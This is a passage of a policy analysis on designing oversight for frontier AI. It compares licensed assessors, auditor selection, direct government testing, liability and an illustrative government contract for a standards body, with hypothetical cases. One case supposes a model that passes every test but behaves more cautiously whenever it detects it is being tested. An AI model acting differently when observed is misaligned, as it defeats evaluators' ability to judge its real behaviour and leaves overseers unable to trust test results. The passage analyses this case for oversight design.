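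In a related model, developers could join government-certified private governing bodies in return for protection from lawsuits. If a body lost its certificate because of one member's safety lapse, every member would lose the protection. Developers would then have a reason to join strict bodies and to watch one another. Thomas points out that this peer pressure would be weak in a body with only a few members.

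California's SB 813, as it stood in April 2026, would have created a state commission to set standards for assessors and license them. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that passed assessment would have received some legal protection. Thomas criticises the bill for giving AI companies no direct role in writing the standards and for letting them stay out. The second criticism is stronger, because a commission can consult companies without giving them votes, but it can't protect the public from a careless developer that never applies.

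All these schemes differ from a contracted standard-setting body because a public authority writes the main standard and the private organisations hold licences rather than contracts. These organisations resemble the assessors that the Cyber AB accredits to check defence suppliers. The FRONTIER Act is a partial exception because each assessor's approved plan contains its own benchmarks, so private organisations would write part of the standard as well as apply it.

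### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer would hire its own assessor. Credit-rating agencies gave bad mortgages good ratings under a similar arrangement. Even if every assessor were honest, a developer could get a lenient assessment by choosing among them. Suppose three assessors each have an independent 30% chance of approving a borderline developer. If the government assigned one at random, the developer's chance of approval would be 30%. If the developer could predict which assessors would approve it and hire one of them, its chance would rise to about 66% (1 − 0.7³).

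The bill has some protection against this. The Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest and could order extra assessments to check a result. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the bill also shields licensed assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the victims can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The main penalty is therefore losing the licence, and revoking one would be hard if the country had only two or three qualified assessors. GAO would report on the state of this market every year.

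The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal clearinghouse, rather than developers, choose the auditor for each job. The clearinghouse would also accredit auditors and help fund their work through fees from companies that opt in. This would address developers' shopping around for a lenient auditor more directly than a conflict-of-interest form does, because an auditor with no say over its next client has much less reason to please the current one.

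The evidence that developers have too much control over evaluators is stronger for access than for funding. According to the Associated Press, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted the work of independent evaluators, but their companies can limit the evaluators' access and stop using them. Developers can also have power over what an evaluator publishes, as OpenAI did with METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

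The evidence on funding is mostly indirect. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, signed a public statement against Anthropic in November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports his claim that numerous safety groups had privately agreed with it but feared losing relationships or future funding if they signed. This is a critic's account of private conversations, and it doesn't show that anyone changed a test result. But the most likely form of bias is that an evaluator who depends on a developer doesn't look into an awkward question, and outsiders would find that hard to detect.

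A developer that expected a bad result might not opt in to the clearinghouse. A neutral auditor would also need access, and the FRONTIER Act is stronger on this point. It would require the largest developers to give assessors access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and require assessors to report any material limits on what they could see. Congress could combine this access duty with neutral assignment of auditors. Even then, an independent auditor with a bad test could reach the wrong answer, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously difficult to build tests that measure what assessors want them to measure.

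The clearinghouse would be a federal body, so it would fail the first condition for a contracted standard-setting body. The government could hire a nonprofit to run it, but the nonprofit's main job would be to choose and assign auditors. Someone else would still have to decide how much risk a model is allowed to pose.

### Direct government review

The government could also test AI itself, as it does cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests vehicles, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. The case for doing the same with AI is that a public authority should decide how much risk the public bears, and that such an authority can't lose a contract or a client for giving an unwelcome answer. Government testing would also avoid the constitutional problems of giving power to a private body.

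Rep. Pramila Jayapal has proposed an ambitious federal charter system for AI companies, modelled on the oversight of national banks (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years. High-risk systems would have to be proven safe in isolated government facilities, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury.

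Beyond testing, the proposal would bar companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure behind them, and would require their boards to include a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. It is still a framework rather than a bill. It doesn't define "AI company", so it's hard to tell which businesses would need a charter. Requiring Congress to approve individual companies could also turn safety decisions into contests between lobbyists.

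The main objection to direct government review is that the American government isn't ready for it. Britain's larger budget suggests that the shortage of money is a choice, and charter fees could raise far more than CAISI's $10 million. But more money would not remove the limits on federal pay or protect the testers from White House pressure.

The government has already intervened directly without a published standard. According to Thomas, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic switch off its Fable 5 model after release. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials later lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. The government can thus act quickly against a model, but without a standard, developers could not know in advance what would trigger a ban, and outsiders could not judge whether the ban or its removal was justified.

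Under this option, public officials would write and apply the rules instead of a contracted body. The officials could still hire private testers or adopt a private measurement standard, provided they decided how much risk is acceptable.

### Letting each company answer for its own products

Some opponents of a new regulator would leave each company responsible for its own products. They argue that the developer knows its model best and can change its precautions without waiting for a committee, and that a company that harms people can face lawsuits and lose customers. This approach also prevents a group of rivals from writing the rules for everyone else, which matters most to a company that the three organisers of the Standards Authority might leave out.

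Companies that join the White House accord make four commitments, according to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. They set up internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, give an internal team the power to make those controls work, and hire an outside auditor to check both the controls and the team. They also have an independent board committee oversee the team and review the auditor's findings.

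The Cato Institute, which favours limited government, likes that companies can choose their auditors and that the auditors don't need a licence. It argues that this avoids the usual problems of government licensing while leaving a record that courts could use to tell recklessness from an honest accident. A public promise may also have some legal force, because the FTC might take action against a company that broke it. But this gives companies a reason to promise little, since the FTC could more easily punish a developer for skipping a test it had promised to run than for never promising one. The Associated Press reports that the administration hasn't explained how it will monitor the commitments.

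Lawsuits also give companies too little reason to prevent the largest harms. Suppose a company with assets of $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can pay no more than $100 billion, so its expected bill is only $1 billion. A company that considered only money would not spend $2 billion on a precaution that removed the whole risk. Insurance might not cover the difference. Thomas notes that private insurers together offer policies of only $500 million on nuclear plants and that the government has to provide further cover.

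Liability therefore makes more sense for harms a company could afford to pay for. For catastrophes, someone has to check the precautions beforehand, and under the accord the company picks the auditor who does this. No organisation writes rules for others under the accord, so of the arrangements in this section it least resembles a contracted standard-setting body.

### What the November elections change

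Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The law firm sees support in both parties for requiring frontier developers to manage their risks, but it expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

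A statute for any of these bodies will need Republican votes, and probably President Trump's consent. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats have. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

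Trahan has begun to revise it. The July version would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November she published a summary of a revision that would allow more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As of 29 November she had not released the full text. Hashim and colleagues report that the revision also covers catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor on its own.

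The change helps states but makes a federal deal harder. In April Thomas described a possible bargain in which industry would accept binding federal rules in return for freedom from separate state ones. If stronger state laws survive, industry gets much less from that bargain. CCIA, a technology trade group, wants a single national rulebook and counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue that depends on CCIA's assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI.

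States may act before Congress does. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more states. On 18 November California published a report, commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, that recommended independent monitors inside AI companies, emergency powers to shut models down, and state power to cap recursive self-improvement. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work with the legislature from January to put them into effect. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, developers could have argued that the monitors were a new audit requirement and that federal law overrode it. Trahan's revision would probably protect the monitors if they went further than the federal rules.

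## How a contract for a frontier AI standards body could be written

None of the bodies proposed in 2026 would write its standards under a government contract, but CAISI could try the arrangement by hiring a nonprofit to write rules like the one on cyberattacks. It would first have to choose a legal instrument for working with the nonprofit. The instruments available to federal agencies differ in who pays, how closely the agency can direct the work and what happens in a dispute.

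### The legal instruments

| Instrument | What it permits | Oversight | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | The agency buys drafts, tests and staff work for its own use | Purchasing rules on competition, conflicts of interest, data and termination | Binds only the contractor |
| Cooperative agreement | The agency funds work that serves the public and takes a substantial part in it | Grant rules, plus whatever the agreement adds | Not meant for buying a service the agency needs |
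| Research agreement (CRADA) | A federal laboratory and a partner share staff, equipment and data | Mostly the agreement itself | The laboratory can't pay the partner |
| Other-transaction agreement | The two sides negotiate terms outside most purchasing and grant rules | Mostly the negotiated terms | Available only for purposes Congress has authorised |
| Federally funded research center | An outside organisation runs a long-term centre with special access to sensitive data | The sponsoring agency directs the work and reviews the need for it at least every five years | Hard to replace once it has unique knowledge |
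| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Competitors cooperate on a national defence need, with some antitrust protection | The Justice Department and the FTC monitor it | The government hires nobody to write the standard |

Federal law distinguishes procurement contracts from cooperative agreements by their main purpose. If CAISI intends to review the drafts and run the tests itself, it is buying a service, so a procurement contract fits best. A cooperative agreement would suit an established standards organisation that was going to write an AI standard anyway and needed money to bring in consumers or independent testers.

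CAISI already uses CRADAs. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces one with a nonprofit that builds software for secure computing across organisations. Another, with the training-data company Scale AI, produced a benchmark called DualChem in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that it has 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. A private organisation can therefore already write tests with the government. But somebody still has to decide what score is too dangerous, and a partner that CAISI can't pay may look to developers for money.

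An other-transaction agreement would let CAISI pay the standards body and negotiate nearly all the terms. CAISI would need authority from Congress that covers writing standards, since agencies mostly use these agreements for research and prototypes. It would also have to negotiate protections that an ordinary contract includes automatically.

NIST already sponsors a federally funded research center for cybersecurity, which the nonprofit MITRE runs. A similar center could keep a secret bank of test questions, because such centers must stay free of commercial conflicts of interest in return for access to sensitive data. It would be less suited to setting thresholds, because its staff would be experts whom nobody chose to represent the people who bear the risk.

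The Energy Department has already used the Defense Production Act to bring nuclear fuel companies together. In April 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) approved the group's updated plans and said it would keep monitoring it with the FTC and the Energy Department. A similar group for AI, which Thomas has suggested as an interim step, could quickly get rival developers talking. But the developers would write the terms themselves, so the government would get cooperation but not a balanced committee.

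None of these instruments binds a developer that hasn't signed one. The government needs a statute to make a standard compulsory, demand access to an unreleased model, charge developers a levy or stop a release. The closest existing statutes, such as export control law, weren't written to enforce a testing standard. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI and cyber threats doesn't grant these powers. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes that the order expressly bars reading its framework as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

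CAISI's access to models is voluntary too. Tom's Hardware reported in May that every major American frontier developer took part in CAISI's pre-release testing and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements are memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and companies can usually withdraw from such memoranda. Until Congress legislates, a contracted body's standards could bind developers only through government purchasing.

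### Conflicts of interest

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, tells officials to look for organisational conflicts of interest before they award a contract. They must avoid, neutralise or reduce any significant conflict, although a senior official can waive the rule if that serves the government's interest. GAO and the courts recognise three kinds, each of which could easily arise in AI:

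- A company helps to write a testing standard and then sells the software that the standard requires (biased ground rules).
- A nonprofit judges models made by one of its main funders (impaired objectivity).
- A contractor sees confidential results for unreleased models and uses them to win other work (unequal access to information).

These rules cover the contractor as an organisation, so they would probably miss a committee volunteer with outside income, like the co-chair in the CareFusion case. They also cover procurement contracts but not CRADAs. Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025, which gave a frontier developer a large stake in a company that writes tests with CAISI. There's no sign that this affected DualChem, but CAISI has to negotiate any protection it wants against such ties in a research agreement.

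Vague rules on independence are also slow to enforce. *Harnessing Private Regulation* (McAllister, 2014) describes Curtis-Straus, a laboratory that certified electrical equipment for the federal workplace regulator, OSHA. After a sale in 2005, one investment firm owned 58% of the laboratory and 32% of Legrand, a manufacturer whose products needed such certification. OSHA objected in 2007, and the laboratory offered a firewall and extra audits. The investor later cut its stake in Legrand to 11%. OSHA still hadn't made a final decision by 2013. A contract for an AI body could avoid some of this delay by setting a numerical limit on ownership stakes and specifying what happens when someone exceeds it.

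### What agencies learned from private inspectors

McAllister studied eight programmes in which six federal agencies relied on private organisations to check compliance with federal standards. Her evidence dates from about 2012, and the organisations did not write the standards. But the agencies had to work out how to supervise expert work done by others, as CAISI would.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran a pilot with six private certifiers of farmed shrimp, most of them based abroad. In questionnaires, the certifiers reported meeting most of the FDA's requirements, but officials who visited them found that most did not fully meet the majority of those requirements. The officials then observed 28 audits. Only four showed that the auditor understood how to identify, evaluate and control the food safety hazards. Some auditors applied another country's standards despite instructions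 to use American ones.

Finding this out took at least 72 to 120 person-days for the six visits to certifiers' headquarters alone, since each visit needed at least four people for three to five days. An agency that doesn't budget for such checks may stop making them. The Agriculture Department's organic food programme had nine staff in 2007, and its inspector general later found that five of its 44 foreign certifiers had never had the required on-site review.

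Voluntary programmes succeeded only when companies gained something from them. The FDA let makers of medical devices hire approved private inspectors. About 8,000 manufacturers were eligible, but the inspectors carried out only 80 independent inspections in eight years. One industry representative asked why a company would pay for an inspection that might lead the FDA to close it down. By contrast, private organisations issued 98.5% of the Federal Communications Commission's equipment certifications in 2011. Companies wanted to get their products to market, and the private organisations often certified equipment in a few days, whereas the commission had tended to take 30 to 90.

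McAllister concludes that private assessment works best when the standard is objective and a mistake does limited damage. If preventing a particular outcome is paramount, she thinks the agency should keep full control. Frontier AI fits poorly on both counts, because testers still disagree about how to score a model and a mistake could be catastrophic. This is a serious argument against contracting out the work at all. The best answer is probably that the government can keep control of a private body's standards if it has enough experts to rerun the tests, though CAISI can't afford those experts on its current budget.

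### Ten terms

The contract below is an illustration, and nobody has proposed it. It assumes that CAISI hires a nonprofit under a procurement contract and that Congress has passed a statute making the approved standards binding. Without that statute, standards written under the same terms would be voluntary.

| Subject | Term in plain words | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The body writes tests and proposes thresholds for harms that the agency names. It doesn't license, investigate or punish anyone. | A private body decides alone how much risk the public bears |
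| Seats and voting | Of 20 members, five come from developers and companies with a stake in them, five are independent technical experts, five speak for likely victims such as hospitals, and five represent the general public. A proposal needs at least 11 votes and two-thirds of the votes cast. | Developers block any rule they dislike |
| Disclosure and recusal | Members declare their income, investments and job talks. Developers with a seat declare what they pay any member. Nobody votes on a question that singles out their employer. | Hidden payments and favours |
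| Funding | The government pays, and the body takes no money from developers or their large investors. | A developer threatens to stop paying |
| Approval | No standard takes effect until the agency approves it. The agency can reject or rewrite it, and publishes its reasons within 60 days. | The body exercises regulatory power without a public authority behind it |
| Deadlines | The body delivers each standard within nine months and shares its drafts every month. If it is late, the agency can issue its own version. | Delay keeps a law from working |
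| Ownership | The government owns the tests, data and software made under the contract. It gets a permanent licence, which a successor can use, for anything the body brings with it. | The agency can't replace the contractor |
| Publication | The body publishes standards, votes and objections for free. Test questions stay in a protected annex that cleared outside reviewers can read. | People can't read the rules, or nobody finds errors in a secret test |
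| Emergency revision | Staff can withdraw a leaked or faulty test the same day. The agency decides on a replacement within 72 hours. The committee votes on it within 90 days, and if the vote fails the agency decides. | A dangerous model passes a useless test |
| Renewal | The contract lasts three years, followed by open competition. The outgoing contractor helps its successor for six months, for pay. | One contractor becomes permanent |

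Under this voting rule, the five industry members can't block a proposal alone, even if four other members abstain, because 11 of the 16 votes cast would still pass it.

Members and their employers or sponsors both have to report payments, so that CAISI could compare the two lists and find payments that a member hid but the employer or sponsor reported. This comparison would miss a payment if both lied, so everyone who works for the body should also know how to contact CAISI anonymously, as McAllister suggests for private inspectors.

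Government funding is the hardest contract term to fulfill. At the salaries Thomas assumes, a technical staff of 30 would cost three times CAISI's budget. If Congress won't appropriate the money, a levy that the government collects from developers would be the next best source, since no developer could stop paying it in protest.

The ownership term must give the government more rights than the usual federal rules do. The government normally gets broad rights to data that a contractor first produces under a contract, but weaker rights to software that the contractor developed with its own money. A contractor could hand over every test question but keep the software that runs them. CAISI should run the full set of tests by itself once a year to find out whether it could manage without the contractor. This would also keep its staff in practice.

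The fallback for missed deadlines depends on the same staff. If the committee stalled, CAISI could work from the monthly drafts, but its staff would still have to know which parts of an unfinished test were wrong. CAISI has some experience writing guidance. In October 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, it and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act without instruction, but setting a binding threshold would be a much bigger job.

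The publication term would also change current practice. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but hadn't released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. Parts of the framework may need to be secret, but the illustrative contract would require the government to separate those parts and make the rest public.

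### When a developer threatens to leave

Suppose a developer called Alder has built the best software for testing how well models can attack computer networks, and only its engineers understand it fully. The committee's draft threshold would delay Alder's next model. Alder says that unless the committee raises the threshold, it will withdraw its engineers and end CAISI's early access to its models.

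Under the funding term, Alder can't take any money with it if it leaves. The ownership term lets the body keep using whatever Alder's engineers contributed under the contract's licence. If the committee stalls without those engineers, the agency can finish the standard.

But the standard might be worse as a result, and Alder could benefit. Testers with weaker software would underestimate what its model can do, perhaps by as much as happened with the weaker harness on ARC-AGI-3. The standard could compensate by setting a lower threshold when a developer withholds its best tools. For example, a model might need extra safeguards if it succeeds in 50% of attacks when tested with Alder's software, or 30% when tested with public software. The right gap would be partly a guess, but the lower threshold would give Alder a reason to share its software.

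The contract can't make Alder hand over the model. In the shrimp pilot, some companies wouldn't let FDA officials watch the audits, and the FDA concluded that it should consider making access a condition of the programme. CAISI could likewise require a developer to sign an access agreement, which it could leave only with a year's notice, before one of its employees gets a seat. A developer that didn't want a seat could still refuse. The government would then have to offer it something, such as faster approval for federal purchases, and hope that the developer valued the offer more than a lenient threshold.

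A supervised self-regulator would handle Alder's threat better because membership would be compulsory, so Alder couldn't leave and keep selling frontier models in the United States. But Alder would also have more ways to influence the rules, since the companies elect some of the governors. A direct regulator with the right statute could demand documents and access and fine Alder for refusing. Neither could make an engineer volunteer what she knows, though the regulator might hire her if Congress let it pay enough.

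### When a model passes but the staff think it is unsafe

A second model meets every requirement. It succeeds in well under half of the simulated attacks and completes 299 runs without exceeding its authorised task. But when the technical staff read the logs, they notice that it behaves more cautiously whenever something suggests it is being tested. They doubt that the clean runs are good evidence of how it will behave in a real company.

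Private inspectors have missed dangers in a similar way. McAllister cites research on auditors who complete a detailed checklist but overlook a serious risk that isn't on it. Auditors gave the Peanut Corporation of America a "superior" rating before a salmonella outbreak, although the company's own product tests had found salmonella.

Under the illustrative contract, staff could withdraw a faulty test, but they would have to explain what was wrong with it. A suspicion about the model might not be enough to justify withdrawing a test. The contract should therefore require staff to report any serious concern to CAISI at once, without waiting for the committee or telling the developer first. American food law similarly requires certain auditors to notify the FDA immediately of a condition that could cause a serious risk to public health. An industry group objected to the FDA's broad reading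 of that rule because it might discourage companies from hiring auditors. AI developers could respond to a reporting rule by showing testers less, which is another reason to make access compulsory.

The contract provides for no further action after that. The body can't hold back the model, and letting it do so before an agency had acted would raise the constitutional problem FINRA faced when it tried to expel a firm. The developer can also fairly complain that it met the published standard and now faces an objection it had no chance to prepare for.

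Congress could let the agency order a short hold, say 30 days, on the basis of a written finding by the staff. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the staff are right. Let q be that share, H the average harm that a justified hold prevents and C the cost of a delay. A policy of holding models on such findings pays for itself if:

qH > C

If a delay costs $100 million and the staff are right one time in ten, each justified hold would have to prevent more than $1 billion of harm on average to outweigh the cost of the delays. A catastrophic attack could easily do that much harm, but a minor fault wouldn't justify stopping a release. The hold should also end automatically unless the agency finds evidence to extend it. Otherwise, staff could keep a model off the market indefinitely because they were still worried about it.

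A direct regulator would do best here, because the people who read the logs would work for the agency that can issue the order. A supervised self-regulator could quickly demand extra tests from a member, and the agency supervising it could suspend the model. But staff at either the self-regulator or the contracted body might hesitate if they expected to work for the developer one day.

### When the agency wants a weaker threshold

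In the last case, the committee votes to require extra safeguards for any model that succeeds in at least half of the simulated attacks. A favoured company's new model succeeds in 60%, and the White House wants it released before a summit. CAISI's leaders tell the contractor that 80% would be a better threshold.

Political pressure on an evaluator is easy to imagine. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. By August Congress was asking why the centre's public reports had stopped. Critics fear that closer ties to the White House could lead officials to change or mute the centre's findings, while others argue that those ties could bring it more attention and money. None of this shows that anyone has changed a result for political reasons.

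If the agency changes the number openly, the contract helps a little, because the committee's 50%, the agency's 80% and the agency's reasons would all be public. A court could also review the reasons if the standard were binding. The agency could still make the change, because the approval term gives it the final say, as the Constitution requires.

Quiet pressure is harder to stop. An official could call the contractor before the committee votes and mention that the contract is up for renewal. The contract could require the contractor to publish a record of every conversation with officials about a pending threshold. But CAISI enforces the contract and might not complain if the contractor left out a call that would embarrass CAISI.

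Several of the other terms make things worse. Government ownership of the tests lets the agency move them to a more obedient contractor, and regular competition gives it a convenient time to do so. Government funding leaves the body with no other income. These terms protect the public by making a bad contractor easy to replace, but they make it just as easy to replace a good one that annoys the White House.

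A supervised self-regulator would be more independent, because a levy would fund it and, in Thomas's design, the president couldn't remove its board members. The agency supervising it could still rewrite the threshold, though, and its industry governors might be happy with 80%. In a direct regulator, the people who proposed the 50% threshold would work for the president. But the regulator would normally have to publish the proposed change, invite comments and defend its reasons in court, so pressure would be more likely to leave a record. A contracted body gets those protections only when the agency adopts its standard as a regulation.

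The protection therefore has to come mostly from Congress. A statute could require public comment before anyone weakens a threshold and require the agency to explain to Congress in advance why it wants to end the contract early. It could also set a minimum safety level that neither the agency nor the contractor may go below. A president who signed such a law would be accepting limits on his own administration.
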